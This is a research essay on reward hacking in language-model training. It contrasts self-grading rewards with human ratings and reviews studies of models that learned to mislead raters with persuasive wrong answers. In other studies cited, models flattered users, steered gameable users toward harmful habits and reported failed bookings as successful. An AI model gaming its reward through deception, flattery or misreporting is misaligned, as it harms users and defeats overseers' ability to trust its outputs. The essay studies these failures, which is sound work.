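# Reward hacking when a model grades itself, compared with grading by people

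## Who supplies the reward, and what it means to exploit it

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its outputs a score, called the reward, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward but does not achieve, or undermines, what the designers wanted the reward to measure.

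The reward for a language model has usually come from people or from a program that can check an answer, but it can also come from the model being trained. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model judge its own answers, arguing that human performance may limit rewards learned from human preferences. Another motive is that human labels are expensive. A model can learn to flatter or fool a human rater. Whether anything similar happens when the model grades itself depends on what it computes as the grade, which varies a good deal between methods.

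### The training loop

Some questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a shop raises the price of a 100-euro coat by 20 percent and then cuts the new price by 20 percent, what does the coat cost? The answer is 96 euros, because the cut applies to 120, but 100 is tempting because the two changes seem to cancel out.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a plain account of what happens to such a question in training. The model answers it many times over, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differ. A grader marks each attempt. An optimiser then changes the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average marks become more likely and the rest less likely. The quantity that drives the change is the advantage, an attempt's reward minus the mean reward of its group:

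$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the coat question and gets 96, 100, 100 and 100. A program that has the right answer awards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the correct attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the method, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. The division changes how much weight each question carries in training, but within this group training still favours 96.

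If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. This is common. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that it happens in 44 percent of groups when the model makes eight attempts per problem.

The formula accepts any numbers as $r_i$, whether or not they reflect the truth, and the optimiser will push the model towards whatever scored above the mean. Most recipes slow the model's drift from a reference copy, whether that drift is good or bad, by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

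Studies in this literature often use two measures of success. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *TTRL* by drawing 16 answers to each question and taking the fraction that are right. Majority accuracy is the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, even if that answer gets less than half the votes. The coat question has a pass@1 of 25 percent and a majority accuracy of zero. If three of the four attempts had been right, the figures would be 75 and 100 percent. Voting favors the most common answer even when its lead is small, which usually helps if the model is good. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with 16 attempts per question and raised its pass@1 on a 2024 competition mathematics exam from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Voting raised the trained model's score to 86.7 percent.

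### When a high score counts as hacking

Unlike the coat question, most tasks people give a language model have no known answer, so training relies on a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the quality people want.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the trouble this causes. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected proxy reward of a policy $\pi$ (a policy is a way of behaving, and a trained model is one) and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies with

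$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and worsens the result. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that pays only for the attic gives 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, though the owner values those outcomes at 1 and 2. The condition for safety turns out to be very demanding. If the robot may adopt any policy at all, including random mixtures, no proxy is unhackable unless it is constant or ranks policies just as the true reward does.

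That result concerns what could go wrong, and by its standard practically every proxy fails. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking to cover only cases where something does go wrong. The definition starts from a base policy, which is the model before this round of training. A proxy is a score that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The paper requires the correlation in order to exclude scores such as the exact negative of the true reward, which would ruin the result if maximised but which nobody would call a proxy.

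The correlation requirement fits self-grading well, because the signals below tend to track correctness at first. The threshold is too strict for it. It requires performance to fall below the starting point, but in experiments with human raters and with model judges, the score rises while accuracy stays roughly the same. The broader definition covers this case too, because it includes raising the score without achieving its purpose.

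### What a human rating measures

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguishes three things that "the reward" can mean when people do the grading. $R^*$ is what the designers want, such as whether a program is correct, as careful experts without a time limit would establish it. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the verdict of an individual rater in limited time (three minutes for a question about a long passage, ten for a program). $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward the optimiser uses. Asking a person about every attempt would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model, called the reward model, to predict raters' judgements. Human-rater reward is a convenient name for rewards from either the raters or the reward model.

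The programming part of the study shows how these quantities can differ. Raters tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases of their own, so the researchers defined $R^{\text{train}}$ as passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This crude stand-in had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another. Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so $R^{\text{train}}$ matched the raters more closely even though it was a worse measure of whether the program worked.

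If the reward model mispredicts people's judgments, training can produce outputs that score well but that a person would reject at a glance. Training can also produce wrong answers that evaluators accept because they look right, which happens when people misjudge the truth. For example, a hurried rater who reads "up 20 percent, down 20 percent, so the changes cancel" may well approve an answer of 100 euros for the coat.

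### Four ways for a model to score itself

A self-generated reward is any reward computed from the outputs, probabilities or verdicts of the model being trained. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides "intrinsic" rewards into those based on agreement and those based on certainty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) groups majority votes, entropy and self-certainty together as internal feedback. The remaining kinds of self-generated reward are self-judging and coherence labelling.

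An agreement reward pays an attempt for matching the group. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write it in one line:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}]$$

The reward is 1 if the attempt's final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise. On the coat question the most common answer is 100, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1. The mean is 0.75, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of −0.75 and each wrong one gets +0.25. These are the advantages from grading by the program that has the right answer, with every sign reversed. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer then gains vote share from round to round. Once every attempt gives that answer, all the advantages are zero, so the error stays.

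Drawing more attempts would not help with the coat question. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate the random error of a finite sample from the bias of the model's overall majority, and conclude that the bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can also earn the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every prompt, since all its attempts then agree. A policy that scores highly while ignoring the task is called a degenerate solution.

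A confidence reward pays for high probability, or low uncertainty, in the model's own text. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use a measure called self-certainty. A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$. Self-certainty is the average distance of those distributions from a uniform one:

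$$\text{Self-certainty}(o \mid q) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\; p(j \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the reply and $o_{<i}$ is the part of the reply already written. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.51, whichever token is more likely. Zhao and colleagues replace the outside reward in GRPO with this score and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The sum covers the whole reply, including the working. If the model writes the "changes cancel" argument in stock phrases but is uncertain over 120 × 0.8 in the correct working, the wrong reply to the coat question gets the higher score.

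A self-judging reward comes from a verdict. The experimenter gives the model the question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and pays 1 for acceptance. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studies the version in which the judge has no reference answer, and argues that such a judge measures how plausible an answer looks. Two error rates matter here. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The total share of answers it accepts is then

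$$\text{pass rate} = \text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{false-negative rate}) + (1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{false-positive rate}$$

Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct, as with the coat, and the judge accepts all of those and 60 percent of the rest. The pass rate is then 70 percent. Training can raise it by making more answers correct or by making wrong answers more acceptable to the judge, and nobody can tell which has happened from the reward alone. Zhou therefore scores every answer with a held-out check, a test of correctness that is never used as reward or shown to the judge.

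Coherence labelling works on a whole set of examples at once. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, take claims such as "the coat now costs 96 euros" and search for True and False labels that maximise

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model predicts each label $y_i$ of claim $x_i$ from all the other labelled claims in the set $D$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and $I(D)$. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and repairs any contradiction this causes. It always keeps a change that raises $U$ and sometimes keeps one that lowers $U$, but less often as the search goes on. The finished labels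 can train a reward model, which then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

In a second item, 200 euros goes up 10 percent and then down 10 percent, and the candidate answers are 198 (correct) and 200. One coherent labelling marks 96 and 198 True. Another marks 100 and 200 True, following the rule that equal percentages cancel. Neither contains a contradiction, and the one whose rule the pretrained model can extend more easily scores higher. Labelling every claim the same way would also make the labels easy to predict, which is why Wen and colleagues include the contradiction term. Their rule for mathematics, that two different answers to the same question cannot both be True, prevents every claim from being labelled True but doesn't, on its own, prevent every claim from being labelled False.

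*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a more general account, which defines coherence as the joint probability that a model assigns to its behaviours across many situations. On this account the method isn't really free of supervision, because it relies on the prior the model learned in pretraining, and it succeeds when that prior approximates the process that generated the data well.

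### Checks from outside

Other rewards do not depend on the model's judgement at all. DeepSeek-AI compared final answers with known ones and ran programs against test cases. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them exploited during training. In formal mathematics, proof checkers such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows. But a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a proof checker verifies the statement that someone formalised, which may not be the one they intended.

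But training can't change such a checker. It computes 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 as 96 at the first step of training and at the ten-thousandth. Unless the experimenters freeze a copy of the grader, a vote, a confidence score or a self-verdict comes from the same parameters that produce the answers, so an update can raise the reward by improving the answers or by changing the grades.

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. That is a good reason to expect better verdicts on some tasks. But the verdicts still come from the model, so for tracing exploitation they belong with self-generated rewards.

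Some designs combine self-grading with tests. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model compares pairs of its own coding attempts, but only those that have passed every test. A bad comparison can therefore favour a clumsy way of working, but not a program that failed a test.

### The hypothesis

Each of these rewards has its own set of wrong outputs that score highly. The outputs that exploitation leads to when a model grades itself therefore depend on the reward signal, so we have to examine the evidence for each signal separately.

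Whether self-grading replaces manipulation of the evaluator with degenerate solutions depends on how the model grades itself. Flattery and plausible but wrong arguments only work on a grader that reads the answer. Vote counts and averages over token probabilities don't involve such a reader, so training against them may instead produce answers that are consistent but empty. A model acting as its own judge does take in the content of an answer and can accept a bad one, which makes the coarse question hard to answer for self-grading as a whole.

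Experiments can test this guess. If the outcome depends on who the grader is, training a model against its own verdicts should lead to the same kind of empty answers as training it against its own votes, and its errors should not be especially persuasive to anyone else. If the outcome depends on whether answers are rewarded for looking right, training against its own verdicts should produce persuasive errors, much as training on human ratings does, and those errors should also fool judges that weren't used in training.

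## Exploiting human raters: persuasion, flattery and targeted manipulation

When people grade a model, the model is rewarded for answers they approve of. Their approval rate, like a model judge's pass rate, can rise because more answers are correct or because the raters accept more wrong ones.

How a model can win approval for a wrong answer depends on what information it has about the rater. A persuasive error needs only a rater who cannot easily check it. Sycophancy, which is agreement with a user's views at the expense of accuracy, requires the user to have expressed a view. For example, if a customer writes "so the coat is back to 100 euros, right?" when the correct price is 96 euros, a yes will please them. Targeted manipulation requires some sign of who is susceptible, so that the model can say yes to a customer who wants reassurance and give the correct price to one who will do the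 sum.

### Wrong answers that raters accept

In 2024, Wen and colleagues set out to show that ordinary training on human feedback produces persuasive errors without anyone intending it. In earlier demonstrations, researchers had told models to deceive people or had used rewards built to be exploited. Wen's team used two tasks with known answers to compare what raters approved with what was right.

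One task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark with passages of about 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 official tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

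They trained models with about seven billion parameters under three rewards. For question answering, they used two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, the reward was the two easy tests described earlier. 35 freelance readers and 10 students then judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after training. These judges did not know which model had produced which answer, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

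| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up doing worse than chance when choosing between two answers. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase.

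Raters judging programs put slightly more effort into the trained model's output, spending longer on it (558 seconds against 540) and writing more tests. The difference was in the output. Both models invented evidence about the passages, but the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained model defended the same answer throughout. Its wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on reading the code and relied on their tests.

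Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness itself. Correctness rose and the false-positive rate went up much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. A detector trained on the model's internal activations did little better than chance at spotting the persuasive errors.

### A rerun with the whole story

The study's importance depends on the claim that the training was ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that claim. While rerunning the original code, which they had meant to build on, they noticed that their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98 percent of the time. Even the original team's checkpoint from before the reinforcement learning answered B in 88.5 percent of cases.

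The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens before the model saw it. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged them insufficient for 86 to 88 percent of the examples. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Because the model usually lacked the information it needed to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could only reward arguments that sounded right, training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness.

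The programming task had a milder version of the problem. A 384-token limit cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and also applied to the programs. The limit may itself have favoured dense code, which could explain some of the unreadable programs.

Chandna and colleagues then corrected one of the three setups, question answering with the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and had the model argue before naming its answer. They found no reward hacking in the corrected setup. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent.

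They also restored the truncation while keeping the newer model and the new prompt. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall, so they again concluded that there was no reward hacking, which they define as rising reward with falling accuracy. Under the broader definition, which also covers a rising score with flat accuracy, this run looks more like a weaker form of the original result than a case where the effect disappeared. The run shows that truncation alone doesn't explain the original fall in accuracy.

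In correspondence, the original team defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation, and the first author pointed out that human judges in earlier work had also lacked full information. The defence is partly right, since nobody can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But the raters in the study could search the passage, while the reward model had nothing to search, and Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in the earlier work had other sources of information. The defence also doesn't justify the cuts to what the model itself could read, which are unrelated to the limits of raters.

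Each corrected run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment. So nobody has shown that the rise from 41.0 to 65.1 percent would vanish in a sound setup, although the reward model behind it was not given the story either. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the study measures how far standard training leads models to act on that incentive.

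The human results still describe what people accepted from those particular models. They support the conclusion that training teaches models to persuade when neither the model nor the grader can determine the truth, but not the broader conclusion that training on human ratings usually does this. When the model can find correct answers and the reward can distinguish them from wrong ones, being right may be the easier way to score well.

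### Users who can be gamed

A model has no information about the paid rater who will judge a given answer, so training on paid ratings can only teach it tricks that work on raters on average. But a conversation with a user reveals a lot about the person who will press thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. Companies have reason to train on those clicks because they are free and track customer satisfaction.

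Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what training on user feedback could do to a model. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to behave safely, and used other language models to simulate the users. In each round, the model held conversations and the simulated users marked some of them as especially good or bad. The researchers then updated the model with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from marks on individual conversations and does not need comparisons between them.

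There were four kinds of conversation. Some users treated the model as a therapist and wanted support for a harmful habit. Some asked it to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error they could not see. Others asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and others raised political questions that revealed their opinions. At first every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging substance abuse and violence, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the risks of what users were considering, and agreeing with extreme political views.

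Few real populations are like that, so the researchers then made only some of the therapy users gameable. A short background text implied that these users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the text distinguished the gameable users by traits other than gullibility.

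The small size of the group offers little protection because the model can treat users differently. Suppose encouragement pleases 2 users in 100 and annoys the other 98. Encouraging everyone would lower overall approval, but the model could encourage only those two and gain their approval without annoying the rest. It can learn to do this in training if the text distinguishes the two groups and there are enough examples.

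The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, even as three quarters of the training set, improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to veto harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but the model began to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to catch. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after training, and did not change at all when 2 percent of therapy users were gameable. When the researchers let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

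All the users were simulated, and the researchers' prompts determined which ones would reward harm. In the advice setting, users who did the harmful thing then had a good experience and rated the chatbot better, which the researchers concede is unrealistic. The experiment therefore does not measure how common gameable users are, but it shows that a simple training method can find them if they exist. Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

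Released models already adjust to cues about the user, without further training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question designed to invite undeserved agreement. Across 14 models, the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

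### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had aimed to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

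The company traced the change to its rewards, to which it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". It also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click records whether a response pleased the user at the time, which can differ from whether the model serves that user well over months.

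OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but they had been told to look at tone and style, not sycophancy. The company went ahead because users had responded well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on live traffic. Those tests had the same weakness as the new reward because both measured whether users liked the responses. A model that had learned to please users would have passed because of that fault.

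OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, but it comes from the company itself, and the update combined several changes. Chandna and colleagues agree that production systems have learned to mislead people. They attribute this to optimisation for user feedback, which they distinguish sharply from the judgements of paid annotators. On this view, the GPT-4o case fits well with the experiment on simulated users but is weaker evidence about ordinary human-rater rewards.

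### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy on preference training in general, the stage in which a model learns from comparisons between replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the argument a precise form. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and write $A = 1$ for a reply that endorses the belief and $A = 0$ for one that corrects it. Training that maximises a reward $r$ while staying close to the starting model has an ideal end point, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescaled. The number $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. For a given prompt, agreement then changes by

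$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

with the covariance and the average on the right taken over the starting model's replies. Agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to carry more of this exponential weight. For small $\beta$ the condition reduces to a comparison of means, and agreement rises if agreeing replies have the higher average reward.

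Suppose the starting model agrees 20 percent of the time with the customer who believes that the coat is back to 100 euros, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correcting one 60 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of comparisons, treats the log-odds of a preference as a difference in reward, which here is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. The trained model then agrees 27 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 65 percent with $\beta = 5$. If the starting model agreed only 1 percent of the time, training at $\beta = 1$ would raise that to just 1.5 percent, because there are so few agreeing replies to reinforce.

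Adding more raters would not help if they share the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that strain from working conditions could create the same problem by shifting many raters' judgements in one direction, though they have not tested this. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, users' clicks would be a particularly bad source of reward.

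The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for replies that endorse a false belief. In the coat example, a penalty of 0.41 brings agreement back to exactly 20 percent. This remedy requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training against the detector may teach the model to exploit it too.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each of a set of factual questions containing such a mistake, they generated 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, and correction did on the rest. They then drew several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As predicted, drawing more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where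 agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected replies were in three public datasets of human comparisons. Ties were the most common outcome in all three, but the preferred reply was more agreeable somewhat more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, as with true factual claims. The troubling cases, where agreement was not appropriate, varied by dataset. On moral claims that the grader judged invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries choose among four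 replies.

This bias is weaker than the simple story about flattery requires, though the worked example shows that optimisation can build on a modest bias. The paper did not train any models on the three collections, so it does not show how much of the bias a trained model would pick up.

Another approach is to measure sycophancy after each stage of training. After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, and then preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through these stages on three benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning generally brought the largest rise on the social sycophancy benchmark, which scores emotional validation, evasive advice and acceptance of the user's framing. The score for Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model, rose from 47.5 to 74.5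 percent at that stage, then fell slightly to 73.7 percent after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four involved OLMo 3.

The best evidence on the other side comes from that same model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked it multiple-choice questions and, when it answered correctly, challenged the answer using eleven wordings. It switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training.

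The cause was an unusual way of labelling half of the comparisons. Instead of asking anyone which reply was better, the developers had labelled the reply from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as preferred and the reply from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected. The large model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the small one, and training on the contrast passed this tendency on, even though the data contained no open examples of it. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the rate of giving in reached 35 percent. With the labels swapped, it fell to 0.6 percent. Training only to imitate the preferred replies produced less than half of the increase seen in full preference training.

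Preference training therefore caused sycophancy here, but not by catering to what human raters like, so this is not an example of a model exploiting a human-rater reward.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring different behaviours. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how firmly a model holds an answer from how hard a user's claim pushes against it. If a model gives the answer 96 a probability of 0.8 and the answer 100 a probability of 0.2, the log-odds in favour of 96 are $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 towards 100 flips the answer. The same claim doesn't flip the answer of a model with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, because its log-odds are about 4.6. Post-training (everything after pretraining) makes models firmer, so they may change their answers less often even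 though the user's claim pushes them just as hard.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every pretrained model already leaned towards a claim placed in the prompt, and leaned further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when the user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models they could measure mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained model gave in more often than its pretrained ancestor at equal firmness. In Tülu 3, the tendency to give in was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, it grew at each stage.

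This accounts for much, but not all, of the conflict. Yang and colleagues found that pretrained models also gave in to objections at high rates, between 59 and 78 percent on mathematical and medical questions. The objections in their tests escalated to include arguments and citations, which may explain the difference. Pretrained models are also hard to test in conversation because they often produce malformed replies.

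On this evidence, preference training can increase sycophancy but doesn't always, and human approval is only one of the causes. The stage-by-stage evidence comes mainly from models with three to eight billion parameters and published training recipes, so it may not apply to the leading companies' models, whose recipes are secret. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger models wrote much of the supervised fine-tuning data, and that those models had been through preference training themselves. Models trained on that data may therefore have learned human raters' tastes indirectly. Sycophancy in a released model is poor evidence of reward hacking unless someone has measured it before and after the reward was applied.

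Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports using feedback that does not come from people, such as oversight by another model, since this could avoid annotators' biases. An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggests that whether it does depends on the judge's instructions. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to increase inappropriate agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with a language model as judge, using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. Another model had written the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, yet the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9 percent with the suppressing ones, and the gap was still growing when training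 ended. With 20 values chosen at random, some rubrics raised agreement and others lowered it.

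## Rewards for agreement and confidence: from sharpening to degenerate answers

A judge that reads answers can favour agreement because of its instructions. Vote counts and token probabilities don't involve such a judge, so a model can raise these scores only by making its outputs more alike or more predictable. It does this mainly by shifting probability towards answers that were already likely, which researchers call sharpening. Sharpening helps when those answers are right, but if training goes on long enough, the model can end up giving answers that have nothing to do with the question.

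### How a vote multiplies the odds

Shapira and colleagues analysed sycophancy using an ideal end point of training, which multiplies each reply's original probability by an exponential of its reward. The same end point applies here as long as the reward stays fixed. The factor is $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and β is now the weight of the KL penalty, so a smaller β shifts probability more strongly towards high-reward replies.

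He and colleagues apply this formula to majority voting. A reply with the majority answer earns 1 and gets the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, while any other reply earns 0 and gets the factor 1. Write $p$ for the total probability of the majority answer before the update and $p'$ for its probability afterwards. Then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a full update multiplies the odds by a constant. With β = 1 the constant is about 2.72, and an answer with a 40 percent share goes to 64 percent after one full update, 83 percent after two and 93 percent after three. Correctness appears nowhere in the calculation. On the coat question, where the wrong answer of 100 euros starts with 75 percent, the share of the correct answer falls from 25 percent to 11, then 4, then 2.

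The gains compound because He and colleagues reset the reference to the current policy before every update. If the original model remained the reference and β were 1, the 40 percent answer would reach 64 percent and stop there. In practice, a fixed reference would do little to limit the gains, since β is usually far below 1. Shafayat and colleagues set it to 0.001, and *No Free Lunch* used 0.005. Even 0.005 gives a factor of $e^{200}$ in this formula, which leaves the other answers with almost no probability.

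One confidence reward, known in the literature as trajectory-level entropy, is the average log-probability of the tokens in a reply. With this reward, a full update raises the probability of a reply with $|y|$ tokens to the power $1 + 1/(\beta|y|)$, then rescales the probabilities. For replies of 200 tokens and β = 0.005, the power is 2, so a reply that is twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable after one update and sixteen times after two. The reward depends on the whole reply rather than its final answer, so the reply that becomes dominant may not contain the most common answer.

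He and colleagues sketch an argument that any reward must sharpen the model in this way if it rises with the model's own probability for a reply, or for the answer it contains. The argument doesn't cover self-certainty, which can give a higher reward to a less probable reply.

### What the convergence theorem needs

For majority voting, He and colleagues state a theorem that the majority answer's share converges to 100 percent, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per update.

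Real training takes one gradient step, which moves the policy only part of the way to a full update, and then holds a new vote. The derivation therefore places the new share somewhere between the old one and the value a full update would reach. This upper limit caps the speed of convergence but doesn't guarantee convergence. In the main text, He and colleagues also assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step. These assumptions aren't enough either, because a share that starts at 40 percent and halves its distance to 50 at each step (45, 47.5, 48.75) rises forever without reaching 50.

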